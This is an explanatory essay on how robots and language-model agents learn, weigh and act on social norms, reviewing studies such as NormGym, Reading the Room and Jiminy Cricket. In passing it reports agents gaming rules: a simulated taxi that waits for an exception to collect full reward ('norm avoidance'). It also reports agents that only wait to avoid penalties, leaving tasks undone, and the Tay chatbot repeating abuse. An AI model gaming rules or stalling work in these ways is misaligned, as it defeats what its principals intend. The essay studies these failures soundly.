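A sentence about conduct may report what people normally do (a descriptive norm) or what they ought to do (an injunctive norm), and the robot needs to tell which. *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings*, by Taylor Olson and Kenneth Forbus, presented a program that learns norms from everyday language and keeps the two kinds separate. The robot would also have to allow for who is speaking. If Ben tells it that nobody else may use the chair by the window, he may be reporting an office norm or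 trying to start one.

Developers of language models use written instructions on a larger scale. Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on a document it calls a constitution. In the method it described in 2022, a model writes an answer, criticises it against a written principle and rewrites it. The developers then train the model on the rewritten answers. Next, a model compares pairs of answers and picks the one that fits the principles better, which replaces some of the work of human raters. The constitution Anthropic published in January 2026 relies mostly on values and the reasons for them, with a short list of fixed prohibitions.

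A document like this could include an instruction to respect the customs of the place where a machine works. But its writers can't know which way a particular office hangs its mugs, so the instruction helps only if the machine can find out what the customs are. *Reading the Room* similarly objects that current training methods in general fix their target in advance.

People also teach by reacting to what a learner does. In a 2022 study by Vivienne Chi and Bertram Malle, people who taught norms to a simulated robot mixed instructions with praise and blame. This mix seems sensible, because instructions and feedback suit different stages of learning. Suppose the cupboard holds eight cloths and only one is for the counter. If Ben says which one, the robot gets it right immediately. If he only says "yes" or "no" after each attempt, the robot will pick 3.5 wrong cloths on average before it finds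 the right one. But once the robot usually gets things right, saying an occasional "no" is less work for Ben than continuing to give instructions.

A "no" can be ambiguous too. If Ben says "no" when the robot wipes the counter with the wrong cloth while he is on the phone, he may be objecting to the cloth or to the noise. Someone trying to teach the robot can add a word or two to say which, but colleagues who frown at it in passing probably won't.

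### Working out a group's rules

Most newcomers have to learn a group's norms mainly by watching. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024) built simulated agents that learn this way. Each agent keeps a list of possible rules, gives each rule a probability, and revises the probabilities as it sees what others do. It assumes that everyone else already knows and follows the same norms. This may be false, but it means the agent doesn't have to work out what each of the others believes.

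Suppose the kitchen robot gives each of two possible rules a 20% chance of being in force. One is that whoever empties the coffee pot refills it, and the other is that the newest member of staff refills it. Refilling the pot takes 1 point of effort, and breaking a norm causes 3 points of discomfort. By the formula used earlier for Ben's choices, with a *k* of 1, people refill the pot 88% of the time if a rule requires them to and 27% of the time if none does.

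Ben, the newest member of staff, empties the pot and refills it on three mornings. Both rules predict this, so the probability of each rises to 90%. Then Ana empties the pot while Ben is standing beside her. He does nothing, so she refills it. If refilling were Ben's job, there would have been only a 12% chance of him doing nothing.

| What the robot has seen | Whoever empties it refills it | The newest person refills it |
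|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 20% | 20% |
| Ben empties and refills it three times | 90% | 90% |
| Ana empties and refills it once | 97% | 59% |
| Ana does so again | 99% | 19% |

The two figures of 90% were too high, because either rule alone would be enough to explain Ben's refills. If the robot had considered every combination of the two rules (neither, either one, or both), it would have put each rule at only 53% after the first three mornings. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's agents update each rule's probability separately, as in the table, because the number of combinations doubles with every added rule. Their 68 possible rules have about 300 billion billion combinations.

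Their simulated world had apple trees, agents with different roles, and a river that grew dirtier unless someone cleaned it. Pollution slowed the regrowth of the apples. Some norms were prohibitions, such as one against taking apples from another agent's territory. Others were obligations, such as one requiring cleaners to clean the river within 20 steps once it was more than 30% polluted. The learner watched three experienced agents for 300 steps while pursuing its own rewards. With five norms in force, it became at least 95% confident of 83% of them on average. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan contrast this with methods that learn norms by trial and error, which can need millions of steps.

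But only 32% of the norms it accepted were real, which works out to roughly four real norms and nine imaginary ones. Some of the imaginary norms overlapped with real ones, as in the example of the pot. Others were about situations that never arose. The cleaner kept the river fairly clean, so nobody ever moved around while it was more than 55% polluted, and the learner concluded that moving around then was forbidden.

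The learner also tended to miss a real norm that was hard to keep. Farmers were supposed to pay the cleaner in apples, but they had to run after the cleaner to do it and often failed. After 300 steps, the learner's confidence in this norm averaged only 0.4. A kitchen robot could similarly conclude that nobody is expected to descale the coffee machine, when people think they should but haven't found the time.

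In another test, old agents died and novices replaced them. A norm against taking too many apples survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps, but the obligations were not reliably passed on even when agents lived for 600. A novice could learn the duties of its role only from the other agent in that role. Agents also chose again every ten steps which norms to follow, so they sometimes abandoned a duty halfway through and gave novices less to learn from.

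Three learning agents that started with no established norms also came to agree on some, many of them arbitrary. The agents were designed to dislike breaking any norm they believed in, so a pointless norm could last once they all believed in it.

### What a frown adds

No agent in these simulations punished another. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan point out that sanctions could both provide evidence that a norm exists and give agents a reason to keep it.

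A violation can be evidence for a norm if the robot also watches how people react. Suppose the robot again gives a 20% probability to the rule that whoever empties the pot refills it. Ana empties the pot and walks off, which lowers the probability to 4%, since people usually follow their rules. Suppose also that someone frowns at 60% of violations if the rule is in force, and that otherwise people who leave the pot empty get a frown 5% of the time for unrelated reasons. If Carla frowns at Ana, the probability rises to 33%, higher than before Ana walked off. If Carla sees the empty pot and doesn't frown, it falls to 2%.

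Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, gave simulated agents a way to learn from such reactions. The agents could show disapproval by zapping each other with a beam, and they learned as follows:

1. Whenever one agent is close enough to zap another, every agent receives a record of what the first agent saw and whether it zapped.
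2. Each agent uses these records to train a classifier, a network that predicts whether the group would disapprove of what it is looking at.
3. An agent earns a bonus for zapping when its classifier predicts disapproval. If it zaps when the classifier doesn't, it pays a penalty twice as large as the bonus.

Agents received no direct reward for keeping the norms, but they had a reason to, because an agent zapped twice in quick succession lost 10 points and was out of the game for a while. Agents never saw each other's rewards. Vinitsky and colleagues compare this with traffic, where people can't broadcast how satisfied they are but can honk at bad driving.

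The researchers tried this in two games. In one, agents plant and eat berries of three colours. Each colour grows faster the larger its share of the total, so the group does best by planting only one colour. Half the agents prefer red berries and half prefer green, and all would rather eat than plant. In the other game, apples grow only if agents concentrate on cleaning up one of two kinds of pollution. An agent's own colour shows which work it did last, and it turns grey if the agent has recently been eating instead.

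Groups with classifiers were better at settling on one colour of berry or one kind of pollution, and they earned more in total, even after subtracting what they lost through punishment. They zapped about as often as ordinary agents in the berry game and more often in the pollution game, so the improvement must have come from whom they zapped and when.

Some groups settled on blue berries, which no agent preferred to red or green. If agents happened to plant a lot of blue early and to zap those who planted nothing, the classifiers learned to approve of planting blue, and the agents then enforced it. A newcomer that knew every agent's taste in berries would not have predicted this norm, but could have learned it by watching who got zapped.

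The classifiers had to stop learning at a fixed point. When the researchers let them continue in the pollution game, the group's earnings rose early and then fell. One possible explanation is that once agents stopped breaking a norm, there were no more punishments to learn from, and the networks forgot it. Similarly, a robot that joins an office where everyone always refills the pot may never hear what people say when someone doesn't.

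Agents that learned only from the zaps they saw themselves did better than ordinary agents, but worse than those with access to the full record. The kitchen robot would also have to rely on the disapproval it saw itself, because an office keeps no record of frowns, and it could not wait for millions of examples. But it would be joining a group that already has norms. It could use the first two steps to predict what its colleagues would disapprove of, and leave it to them to express that disapproval.

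### An unfamiliar café

A language model might need fewer examples because it can put a possible norm into words and check it against what happens. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *NormGym*, tested whether current models can do this. They used 50 arbitrary norms, so that a model could not rely on the familiar norms that such models predict well. These norms concern four things:

- where agents may go (12 norms), such as a norm that everyone leaves by the left door;
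- how or when they may act (11), such as a norm that they move only on even-numbered turns;
- how they fit in with others (16), all about the shape of a queue, which may have to zigzag away from the counter;
- how they share things (11), such as a norm that people in orange shirts sit in one part of the room and people in green shirts in another.

The newcomer starts in a simulated café with other agents, who order, sit down and leave. Agents can break the café's norm, but one that does gets a red cross for one turn and loses 20 points, twice the reward for reaching a goal. The newcomer knows from its instructions that there may be a norm and what the red cross means. It has 200 turns to work out the norm. On each turn it makes a move, writes down its best guess, and rates its confidence. At least one of the other agents ignores the norm, so there are violations to learn from.

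Li and colleagues then fixed the newcomer's final guess and tested it in three new runs in the café and three in another place, such as a bank or a library. They set up each run so that the shortest route to the newcomer's goals would break the norm. A run counted as a success only if the newcomer reached both its goals without ever breaking the norm, so a model could not score well by standing still.

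They tested seven language models, and also gave GPT-5.6 Sol the correct norm to see how well it could follow one.

| Newcomer | Success in the café | Success elsewhere | Goals reached in the café |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% | 95.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% | 86.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% | 90.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 3.3% | 4.0% | 49.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 1.3% | 0.6% | 38.3% |
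| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 0% | 0% | 11.7% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 0% | 0% | 3.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% | 88.7% | 99.7% |
| Best person for each norm | 88% | 88% | 100% |

Most of GPT-5.6 Sol's failures came from not having worked out the norm, since telling it the norm cut its failure rate from 56% to about 9%. Navigation was not the main problem for the three strongest models, which nearly always found their way around the café. The models also did nearly as well in an unfamiliar place as in the café, which suggests that when they learned a norm, they learned more than a route. Newer models have come out since, and these scores may soon look low.

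No model was best with every kind of norm. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 67% of runs in the café with queueing norms, compared with 21% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When the norms were about sharing, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 48% of runs and Claude Opus 5 in 30%. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in 38% of runs with queueing norms but never succeeded with norms about how or when to act.

The researchers also trained agents by ordinary reinforcement learning, with a million steps of practice for each norm. The better of two versions succeeded in 12.7% of runs in the café. When the researchers removed the penalties for violations and collisions, these agents reached nearly all their goals but still usually broke the norm. With the penalties, they spent more than half of their turns waiting, and in about a fifth of runs they only waited, which kept the norm but left the task undone.

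The 88% human success rate counts only the best result for each norm. Fifty people each tried two of the 25 norms, so about four people tried each one. If each person had succeeded only 41% of the time, at least one of the four would still have succeeded about 88% of the time. The figure shows that people can solve most of these tasks, which is why Li and colleagues collected it, but it doesn't show that a typical person does better than Claude Opus 5.

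### Learning from other people's mistakes

The stronger models' guesses improved quickly over the first 50 turns or so, then barely changed, although the models kept breaking norms and receiving red crosses. Their guesses improved most after their own violations, less after they saw someone else's, and hardly at all after they saw others comply. People mostly reported learning from watching others, or from both kinds of evidence.

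In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol inferred a rule against coming within a distance of six of a member of another group. Between turns 40 and 96, other agents made 173 moves that broke this supposed rule, and none earned a red cross. Every violation in this café earns a red cross, so one of those moves was enough to refute the idea. Even if the model assumed that only half of violations did, the chance of ten such moves all going unpunished would be less than one in a thousand. It gave up the idea only at turn 96, after getting a red cross itself.

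The design of the test may explain part of this. Whenever a model broke the norm, its instructions for that turn included a written notice, and a note of it stayed in its memory. When another agent broke the norm, the model had to spot a red cross in an image. Its written record of earlier turns left out these crosses unless the model had mentioned them in its own reasoning, which the record kept for only the last ten turns. A fairer comparison would record everyone's red crosses in the same way. But the design can't fully explain the run with the 173 moves, because there were about three of them per turn, so the model saw plenty of counterexamples even within ten turns.

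Robots need to learn by watching others because their own mistakes annoy people. If ten people in an office each break a norm once a month, a robot there could see ten violations a month, along with any frowns that follow, without having to upset people by committing all ten itself.

Like Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's learner, the models inferred norms that did not exist. Claude Opus 5's final guess often listed four or more rules. Across the 50 norms, 43% of its rules were invented, and another 29% only repeated its instructions, such as to avoid collisions. In one case it correctly described how the queue should bend, then added that agents had to leave by a particular route and keep out of certain areas. GPT-5.6 Sol listed fewer rules, of which 34% were at least partly right. GPT-5.6 Sol also classified all these rules, so the percentages are only approximate. An invented rule lowers a model's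 score only if it interferes with a goal or leads the model to break the real norm, which may explain why Claude Opus 5 came first despite inventing so many.

### Practising on other norms

Li and colleagues also tried training a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, to learn norms better. They trained a separate copy for each of the four kinds of norm, using 33 of the norms for training and the other 17 for testing. In one kind of training, the model picked the right norm from a list. In another it chose permitted moves, and in a third it judged whether another agent's move broke the norm. A fourth kind combined the second and third.

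Before training, the model never succeeded in the café with the 17 new norms. Training it only to judge others' moves left its success rate at zero, training it to choose moves raised the rate to 2.0%, and training it to pick norms from a list raised it to 3.9%. Combining the three raised it to 13.7%. Each percentage comes from only 51 runs, three for each norm, so 13.7% is 7 successes and 2.0% is one.

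Training raised the model's accuracy at judging others' moves under new norms from 53% to 80%, where guessing would give 50%. But in the café, its guesses about the norm still hardly changed after it saw other agents act or get punished. It could use evidence about a norm when someone presented the evidence and asked about it, but it rarely did so while also trying to order a coffee and find a seat. A larger model might benefit more from the same training, but the researchers did not test this.

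### Norms that open a conversation

In NormGym, a red cross is a clear signal to the newcomer that a norm has been broken. People often express disapproval less clearly, for example by going quiet. *Reading the Room* studies this harder case with a group of language models that discuss difficult exam questions. A newcomer, played by the small model Gemma 3 4B, joins two members played by GPT-5 nano. The members share their reasoning only if the newcomer's last message followed the group's norm. Otherwise they reply "No response." The newcomer benefits from learning the norm because it is more likely to answer correctly when it sees the members' reasoning.

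The researchers wrote 48 arbitrary norms for these messages, such as including a tick, ending with "(end)", replacing "and" with the invented word "drendal", or using the word "true" exactly twice. At first the newcomer mostly watched the members talk, then gradually joined in more across 50 questions.

At first, the newcomer had only a memory of its last ten discussions. It almost never followed the norm, and its accuracy on the questions stayed below 30%. Claude Sonnet, a stronger model, also largely failed to follow the norms in this setup. But the newcomer's instructions did not mention a norm. They told it to take part in reasoned debate, and to find constructive ways to restart the discussion if others seemed unwilling. So this result mainly shows that the models did not suspect a norm when others ignored them, and it leaves open whether they could have found the norm if they had looked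 for one.

The researchers then added a second model that edited the newcomer's messages before it sent them. They tried four methods:

- *Direct Edit* rewrites the message to resemble the members' conversations, without stating a rule.
- *Infer + Edit* first describes the norm in a sentence or two, then applies it.
- *Contrastive* compares messages that got proper replies with messages that didn't.
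- *Theory of Mind* estimates what each member believes the norm to be.

All four methods helped. Direct Edit, the closest of the four to plain imitation, was the most reliable, and its messages followed the norm about 61% of the time. Infer + Edit depended much more on the model used. Its messages followed the norm 63% of the time with Gemma 4 31B but only 6% with Qwen3 8B.

Norms that required adding a symbol or a fixed phrase were the easiest, at 61% across all methods and models. Norms that required an exact number of something were among the hardest, at 17%. A model could work out that "true" must appear exactly twice and still lose count, so some of these failures may not be failures to learn the norm.

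### Copying habits as well as norms

Members of real groups also have habits that nobody else cares about. To test whether the newcomer could tell these from the norm, the researchers gave some to individual members, such as adding a star to their messages. The newcomer would get proper replies with or without the star.

The methods that followed the norm best also copied the most habits, and many newcomers copied habits more often than they followed the norm. In one case, the norm was only to include a lightning bolt, but the newcomer concluded that every message also needed a star, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish". The two methods designed to take the group's reactions into account copied habits somewhat less.

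The members' own messages contained useful evidence. If one member never uses a star and the other keeps talking to it, the star is probably not required. Ben's knock on the coffee machine is probably not required either, because Ana gets her coffee without knocking and nobody frowns at her.

Copying a habit can still be sensible when it takes little effort, as with the knock, so the researchers made copying more demanding. They limited the newcomer to 200 words and gave members long-winded habits, such as opening with a sonnet or reasoning in at least twelve numbered steps. Both the newcomer and its editing model were told about the limit.

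The newcomer then answered fewer questions correctly and followed the norm less often with nearly all the methods and models. Both measures fell by more than half with Gemma 4 31B, the strongest editing model. The researchers conclude that the models kept copying, unlike the preschoolers who copied fewer needless actions when copying had a drawback.

This reading is plausible, but they infer the copying from drops in the other two measures. A single lightning bolt may instead have been harder to notice in a conversation full of sonnets. Counting the sonnets in the newcomer's own messages would help settle the question.

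### Why one test found more copying than the other

A similar check in NormGym had a more encouraging result. Li and colleagues took eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had followed perfectly and gave all the other agents an irrelevant habit, such as leaving by the same door or pausing after every move. GPT-5.6 Sol still succeeded in every run for six of the eight norms, and the researchers report that it never mistook the habit for the norm.

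It did worse with the other two, both of which forbade agents to leave by a particular door. In one of them, it missed the forbidden door. It did not describe the agents' habit of pausing as the norm itself, but it wrongly inferred a rule about queueing and giving way from the pauses.

The two tests differ in several ways that could explain the contrast. GPT-5.6 Sol was among the strongest models in NormGym, while the discussion group used GPT-5 nano, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 4 31B to edit the messages of an even smaller newcomer. Li and colleagues also chose norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had already mastered and tested whether a habit would disrupt its performance, whereas the discussion group's task was not made that easy.

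The tests also measure different things. The discussion study counted every copied habit, harmful or not, while NormGym counted only violations and goals the newcomer failed to reach. GPT-5.6 Sol could have copied the others' habit of pausing after every move and still had a perfect score.

The form of punishment probably matters too. In the café, a red cross appears as soon as someone breaks the norm, so the newcomer can look at what that agent has just done. It also sees other agents get crosses. In the discussion, "No response." follows a whole message, which could have broken a norm about its length, its symbols or any of its words. The established members never break the norm, so only the newcomer gets this reply.

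Suppose a newcomer's message lacks four things that the members' messages contain, and only one is the norm. The reply "No response." doesn't show which one. If the newcomer adds all four, the members will start talking to it, but it still won't know which one they wanted. To find out, it would have to leave one out and risk being ignored again. In the café, by contrast, when an agent steps through a door and gets a red cross, everyone watching can rule out some possibilities.

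Researchers could separate these explanations by running the same models through both tests, with the same instructions about whether there is a norm. They could then change one thing at a time, for example by having members of the discussion group say which sentence they objected to.

The kitchen robot could usually ask what it did wrong, which the newcomers in both tests could not do. In the café they could only move or wait, and in the discussion group a question that broke the norm would have met with "No response." GPT-5.6 Sol improved when Li and colleagues told it the norm, which suggests that a straight answer would help the robot a great deal. If Carla frowns while the robot is putting the mugs away, and it can think of sixteen possible reasons, four well-chosen yes-or-no questions would identify the right one. But the robot would first have to notice the frown, and Carla might say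 nothing was wrong even if something was.

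## Acting on learned norms: conflicts, exceptions and bad norms

If Carla does explain her frown, the robot has learned a norm, but it still has to decide what to do when that norm conflicts with its other goals.

A simple method is to subtract a penalty from the value of any action that breaks a norm. Suppose Ana asks a robot for a yoghurt and the only ones in the fridge are Carla's. Giving Ana one of those is worth 6 points, and fetching one from the shop is worth 4 because the trip uses battery charge. A program trained on people's verdicts classifies taking Carla's yoghurt as wrong. With a penalty of 1, taking it is still worth 5, so the robot takes it. The robot goes to the shop only if the penalty is above 2.

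A very large penalty can lead to bad choices when the program is wrong about a norm. Suppose it misjudges the office's shared milk as off limits. Tea with milk is worth 6 and tea without it is worth 1, so with a penalty of 10, Ana gets black tea every morning. With a penalty of 3, the robot would use the milk and still leave Carla's yoghurt alone while the shop is open. But if the shop is closed and the alternative is to bring Ana nothing, worth 0, the robot would take the yoghurt.

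### A conscience for adventure games

Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021), in *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, tried this method on 25 text adventure games from the 1980s, in which players type commands and earn points for solving puzzles. A team spent six months labelling over 400,000 lines of the games' source code so that the researchers could score the morality of whatever an agent did. The games often reward bad behaviour. When experts played them through, 17.2% of the actions that earned points were immoral by the researchers' labels.

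A language model suggested commands, and the agent chose among them using values it had learned by trial and error. A second language model, trained on moral judgements of short scenarios, estimated how wrong each command was when phrased as a first-person sentence. If this score passed a threshold, the agent subtracted 10 from the command's value, which usually ruled it out.

The average immorality score fell 39%, from 3.13 to 1.90, while the share of the game that agents completed hardly changed (from 3.68% to 3.64%). Immorality fell in 22 of the 25 games, although one game, *Starcross*, accounts for about 30% of the average fall.

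When the researchers replaced the second model with their own labels, the score fell to 0.13. The penalty therefore worked well, and most of the remaining bad behaviour came from the second model's poor verdicts. That model answered only 63.4% of a hard set of test questions correctly, and it received the command without its context.

Hendrycks and colleagues also tried subtracting 0.5 from the agent's reward after each wrong action. Even when they used their own labels to identify wrong actions, immorality fell only to 1.26. An agent that learns this way has to do something wrong before it can learn not to, though the penalty was also much smaller.

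The agents played poorly, so the results are weak evidence of how much a conscience would hurt a skilled agent's performance. Experts who finished the games had an average immorality score of 14.12, even though they took few unnecessary immoral actions. An agent able to finish the games might have to choose between winning and behaving well.

### Counting violations separately

A large enough reward can outweigh any fixed penalty. If Ana wanted a yoghurt so badly that Carla's was worth 15 to her, a penalty of 10 would still leave it worth 5, which is more than the trip to the shop is worth.

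In *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, Alcaraz (2026) prevents the agent from accepting more expected norm violations in exchange for a higher reward. The agent estimates both the reward and the number of violations each action will lead to. It keeps only the actions with the fewest expected violations, then picks the one with the highest reward. Because the estimate includes future violations, the agent can break a norm now if this saves it from breaking several later.

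During training, another part of the system decides whether each norm applies, using arguments from people with a stake in it. In one example, a norm forbids stopping on the road. A taxi company argues that taxis may stop to pick up passengers. The police reply that this exception doesn't apply when a parking space is nearby. The norm stops applying only if an argument against it remains unrefuted.

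Alcaraz tested this on a simulated taxi in a small grid. After two million training steps, the taxi delivered its passenger without breaking any norm and earned 77 of a possible 79 points. In another version, the taxi no longer lost points for delays before a pickup. It learned to wait until evening, when an exception for late passengers let it drive fast, and it earned the highest possible reward without committing a violation. Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance. If the office let anyone take food that was about to expire, the kitchen robot could similarly hide Carla's yoghurt at the back of her shelf until its last day, then take it.

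A strict agent can also be too cautious. Suppose one action is worth 10 points with no expected violations, and another is worth 15 points with 0.2 expected violations. The strict agent chooses the first. Alcaraz offers a version with a margin of tolerance, which would choose the second action if the margin were 0.3. But the margin also lets the agent accept violations in return for more reward. With a margin of one violation, the taxi took a shortcut across a forbidden stretch of pavement.

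The thesis also presents a program that, given a norm, learns exceptions to it from records of behaviour. Alcaraz tested this program separately, and wrote the taxi's norms and arguments by hand. The tests therefore don't show whether an agent could learn from watching people and then act on what it had learned.

### Noticing that a norm applies

The taxi's software checked every norm at every step, whereas a language model controlling a robot would first have to identify which norms were relevant.

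*NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 550 simulated scenes covering eleven everyday tasks. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro each received a picture of the scene, a list of possible actions and a goal, such as eating the bread on the table. Every goal could be reached with or without breaking a norm. One version of the instructions didn't mention norms, another named a general kind of norm, such as traffic rules, and a third stated the norm itself.

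| What the instructions included | Norm kept | Norm kept and goal reached |
|---|---|---|
| No norm | 24.7% | 20.3% |
| The general kind of norm | 43.9% | 34.5% |
| The norm itself | 63.8% | 50.6% |

When the instructions did not state the norm, the models reached the goal in 67.4% of runs. In nearly half of all runs, they reached it by breaking the norm.

They never washed a dish after eating from it or put a mop back after using it unless the instructions hinted at a norm. Both norms require another action after the goal has been reached, and a run ended once the model judged its task complete. This may explain part of the failure, but leaving the dish dirty or the mop out would still be a fault in a kitchen. The norm about the coffee pot also requires an action after the goal has been reached, since Ben's cup is already full when the pot needs refilling.

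When Zhao and colleagues then gave Gemini 3 Pro five norms retrieved from the NormBank collection, its compliance rose only from 21.6% to 24.5%. A written description of the relevant parts of the scene raised it to 67.1%. They conclude that the model had more trouble spotting what mattered in the scene than knowing norms in general.

This is plausible, but the comparison probably exaggerates the difference. Some of the descriptions nearly gave the norm away. The one for a friend's bedroom included an instruction to consider whether to go in even though the door was open. The researchers also did not check separately whether the retrieved norms were relevant.

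Knowing the norm sometimes made the task harder to complete. In one task, the models had to ask someone for directions without interrupting a conversation. Stating the norm raised compliance from 68.7% to 92.7%, but the share of runs in which they both complied and reached the goal fell from 56.0% to 42.7%. With the norm stated, they complied but failed the task in half of the runs. GPT-5.6 Sol rarely failed in the simulated café once Li and colleagues had told it the norm, but that test used a different model and different tasks.

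### When two norms conflict

Sometimes an agent can't keep every norm, however well it knows them. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, define a conflict as a case where two things are each required but are impossible together. Their example is a vacuum-cleaning robot with four norms, to which they gave these weights:

- Keep the rooms clean: 1.
- Don't talk to people while they are speaking: 5.
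- Don't get damaged: 200.
- Don't injure people or let them get injured: 40,000.

The robot may suspend a norm at any step, at a cost that depends on the norm's weight, and it looks for the plan with the lowest total cost. Suppose someone who is talking is about to walk into a dangerous mess. If a warning takes three steps, interrupting costs 15. Staying quiet costs at least 40,000, so the robot speaks up. (The method also gives less weight to later costs, which these sums ignore.)

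If the weights of norm violations are simply added up, interrupting people for 8,000 steps counts as much as one injury, and a robot would let someone get hurt if that avoided enough interruptions. Kasenberg and Scheutz also describe a strict ranking, in which a more important norm always takes priority and weights are used only among norms of equal rank. With injury ranked above interruption, the robot would protect people from injury however many interruptions that took, but someone would have to decide which norms should never be traded off against less important ones.

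The researchers chose these weights themselves. A robot that learned from annotated judgements might instead use people's ratings of how appropriate each act is, but these are a poor substitute. Suppose Ben cuts his hand badly, and the robot can help him only by taking Carla's clean towel without asking and interrupting a phone call. On the earlier 0-to-9 scale of appropriateness, people have rated leaving an injured colleague without help at 0.5, taking someone's towel at 2.5, and interrupting a call at 3. If the robot measures each act's wrongness as its distance from 9 and adds up the results, leaving Ben scores 8.5 and helping him scores 6.5 + 6 = 12.5, so the robot leaves him without help.

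The raters answered sensibly, but the scale stops at 0, so they could not record that neglecting an injured person is hundreds of times worse than taking a towel. They also rated taking the towel on its own, and probably imagined someone doing it for no good reason. The designers could ask about conflicts directly, but 20 norms form 190 pairs, and the right answer for each pair may depend on the circumstances.

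The evidence suggests that language models' general knowledge may not be enough to resolve such conflicts. *Where Norms and References Collide* (Abrams, Eskandari Miandoab and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could use norms to work out which object a person meant. In the kitchen, if Ana asks for "the mug" and one of the two on the counter is dirty, she presumably means the clean one, but the answer is less obvious if the clean one belongs to Carla. Even the strongest models tested struggled to apply norms consistently in tasks such as cleaning, tidying and serving, particularly when the norms were implicit, vague or in conflict.

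### Exceptions and the purpose of a rule

People also break norms when no other norm requires it, and others often don't mind. In *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, Edmond Awad, Sydney Levine and colleagues asked people whether it would be acceptable to cut a queue in various situations. They wanted to model how people judge cases that no existing rule covers.

Suppose six people are waiting for the coffee machine. Someone who goes to the front and takes a minute to make a coffee adds six minutes to their combined wait. Someone who reaches past them for a teaspoon adds a few seconds. A third person returns to the front because she has already queued and the machine only half filled her cup. A robot that had stored the rule "join the back of the queue" would send all three to the back. If it had learned that people queue to share the waiting fairly, it could object only to the first,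 even if it had never seen anyone come back with half a cup.

Designers can instead write the exceptions down. Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, do this for a robot that helps people with mild cognitive and physical impairments at home. The robot must tell the user about a meal within ten minutes of mealtime, or remind them later if they are busy. It must call for emergency support within four minutes of finding someone on the floor, but if the person doesn't agree to this, it must not call during those four minutes. It must also call within two minutes of a smoke alarm.

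Suppose a man falls and refuses help, and the smoke alarm goes off a minute later. One rule requires the robot to call by the third minute, and another forbids it from calling before the fourth. Software can find such conflicts before anyone uses the robot, which is an advantage of written rules. The researchers suggest shortening the ban to one minute so the robot can obey both rules.

But the ban is meant to let the man decide about his own care, and refusing help after a fall doesn't mean he would refuse it in a fire. A robot that had learned this would call for help when it heard the alarm, even if the ban had not expired. The shorter ban happens to give an acceptable result here, but it protects him less when there is no fire.

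Reasoning from a norm's purpose works less well for arbitrary norms, which have no obvious purpose. A robot that asked what an office gains from hanging its mugs with the handles to the left would find no benefit, and might conclude that every occasion was an exception. For such norms, the robot has to learn which exceptions people accept by watching when they disapprove.

### Norms that a machine should not adopt

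Suppose the office staff expect Dev, who cleans the building, not to use the good coffee machine. Nobody says so, but people go quiet when he uses it. A robot with excellent normative competence would pick this up within days and might stop serving him. A better learner would only absorb the prejudice faster, because the evidence for it looks much like the evidence for the norm about the pot. In both cases, people comply and show disapproval when someone doesn't.

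Olson (2022), in *Towards Unifying the Descriptive and Prescriptive for Machine Ethics*, argues that if a machine's norms come entirely from data, any decent moral beliefs it has are due to luck, because it would have accepted the opposite beliefs just as easily from different teachers. Olson's example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. Tay learned from the people who wrote to it, began repeating abuse, and was offline within a day.

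Olson thinks machines should still learn from people, because a machine can only find out about conventions, such as what to wear to a meeting, from others. But it should also have a few basic moral principles, such as one against harming people, that no amount of data can overturn, and it should check what it learns against them.

A machine could then distinguish what these people think one should do from what one should actually do. Their prejudice would still be useful evidence of what they think. The robot could predict that the room will go quiet when Dev gets his coffee and still make it for him.

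Olson also proposed a test, based on one that psychologists use to see whether children distinguish morality from convention. Researchers would first train a machine on ordinary judgements, then on a corrupted set that reverses the verdicts and adds false exceptions, such as a claim that people may harm each other in a coffee shop. After this, the machine's judgements about conventions should have changed, but not its judgements about harm. The test must check both, because a machine that had stopped learning would also keep its judgements about harm. Olson did not run the test in that paper, so it gives no evidence that such limits would hold.

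One objection is that the programmers who choose the principles have opinions, just like the people on Twitter, and the machine would merely give theirs more weight. Olson replies that very abstract principles depend less on the outlook of any one society. But abstract principles also leave more to interpretation. Under a principle against harm, someone would still have to decide whether keeping Dev away from a coffee machine harms him.

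The choice can be shared more widely. Hendrycks and colleagues labelled an action as morally relevant if it was so under at least one of several ethical traditions. But they still picked the traditions, and they strongly discourage using the labels in real products. Calinescu and colleagues recommend involving users, lawyers, ethicists and others when writing a robot's rules, which would help Dev in the office only if he were included.

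Even without moral limits, someone has to decide whose behaviour the machine learns from. A designer who has it learn from the people in this office is also choosing their prejudice. The objection is therefore a good reason to argue openly about the limits rather than to leave them out.

### When a norm forbids helping

Suppose Ana, who has diabetes, is shaking from low blood sugar. The only sugary drink in the kitchen is a carton of juice on Carla's shelf, and Carla is on a flight. Getting the juice is worth 30 points to Ana. On another day she is only thirsty, and it is worth 4. Carla values the juice at 2, and the robot's only alternative, doing nothing, is worth 0. A sensible robot would give Ana the juice on the first day but not on the second.

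| How the robot decides | Ana is ill | Ana is thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Never does what it has not seen people do | Refuses | Refuses |
| Adds up Ana's and Carla's preferences | Gives | Gives |
| Subtracts a penalty of 10 from Ana's gain | Gives | Refuses |
| Minimises violations, knowing only the norm about the shelf | Refuses | Refuses |
| Minimises violations, with a second norm to help people who are ill | Gives | Refuses |
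| Weighs the norm about the shelf at 5 and helping the ill at 1,000 | Gives | Refuses |
| Puts a principle against letting people come to harm above learned norms | Gives | Refuses |
| Considers why people have their own shelves | Gives | Refuses |

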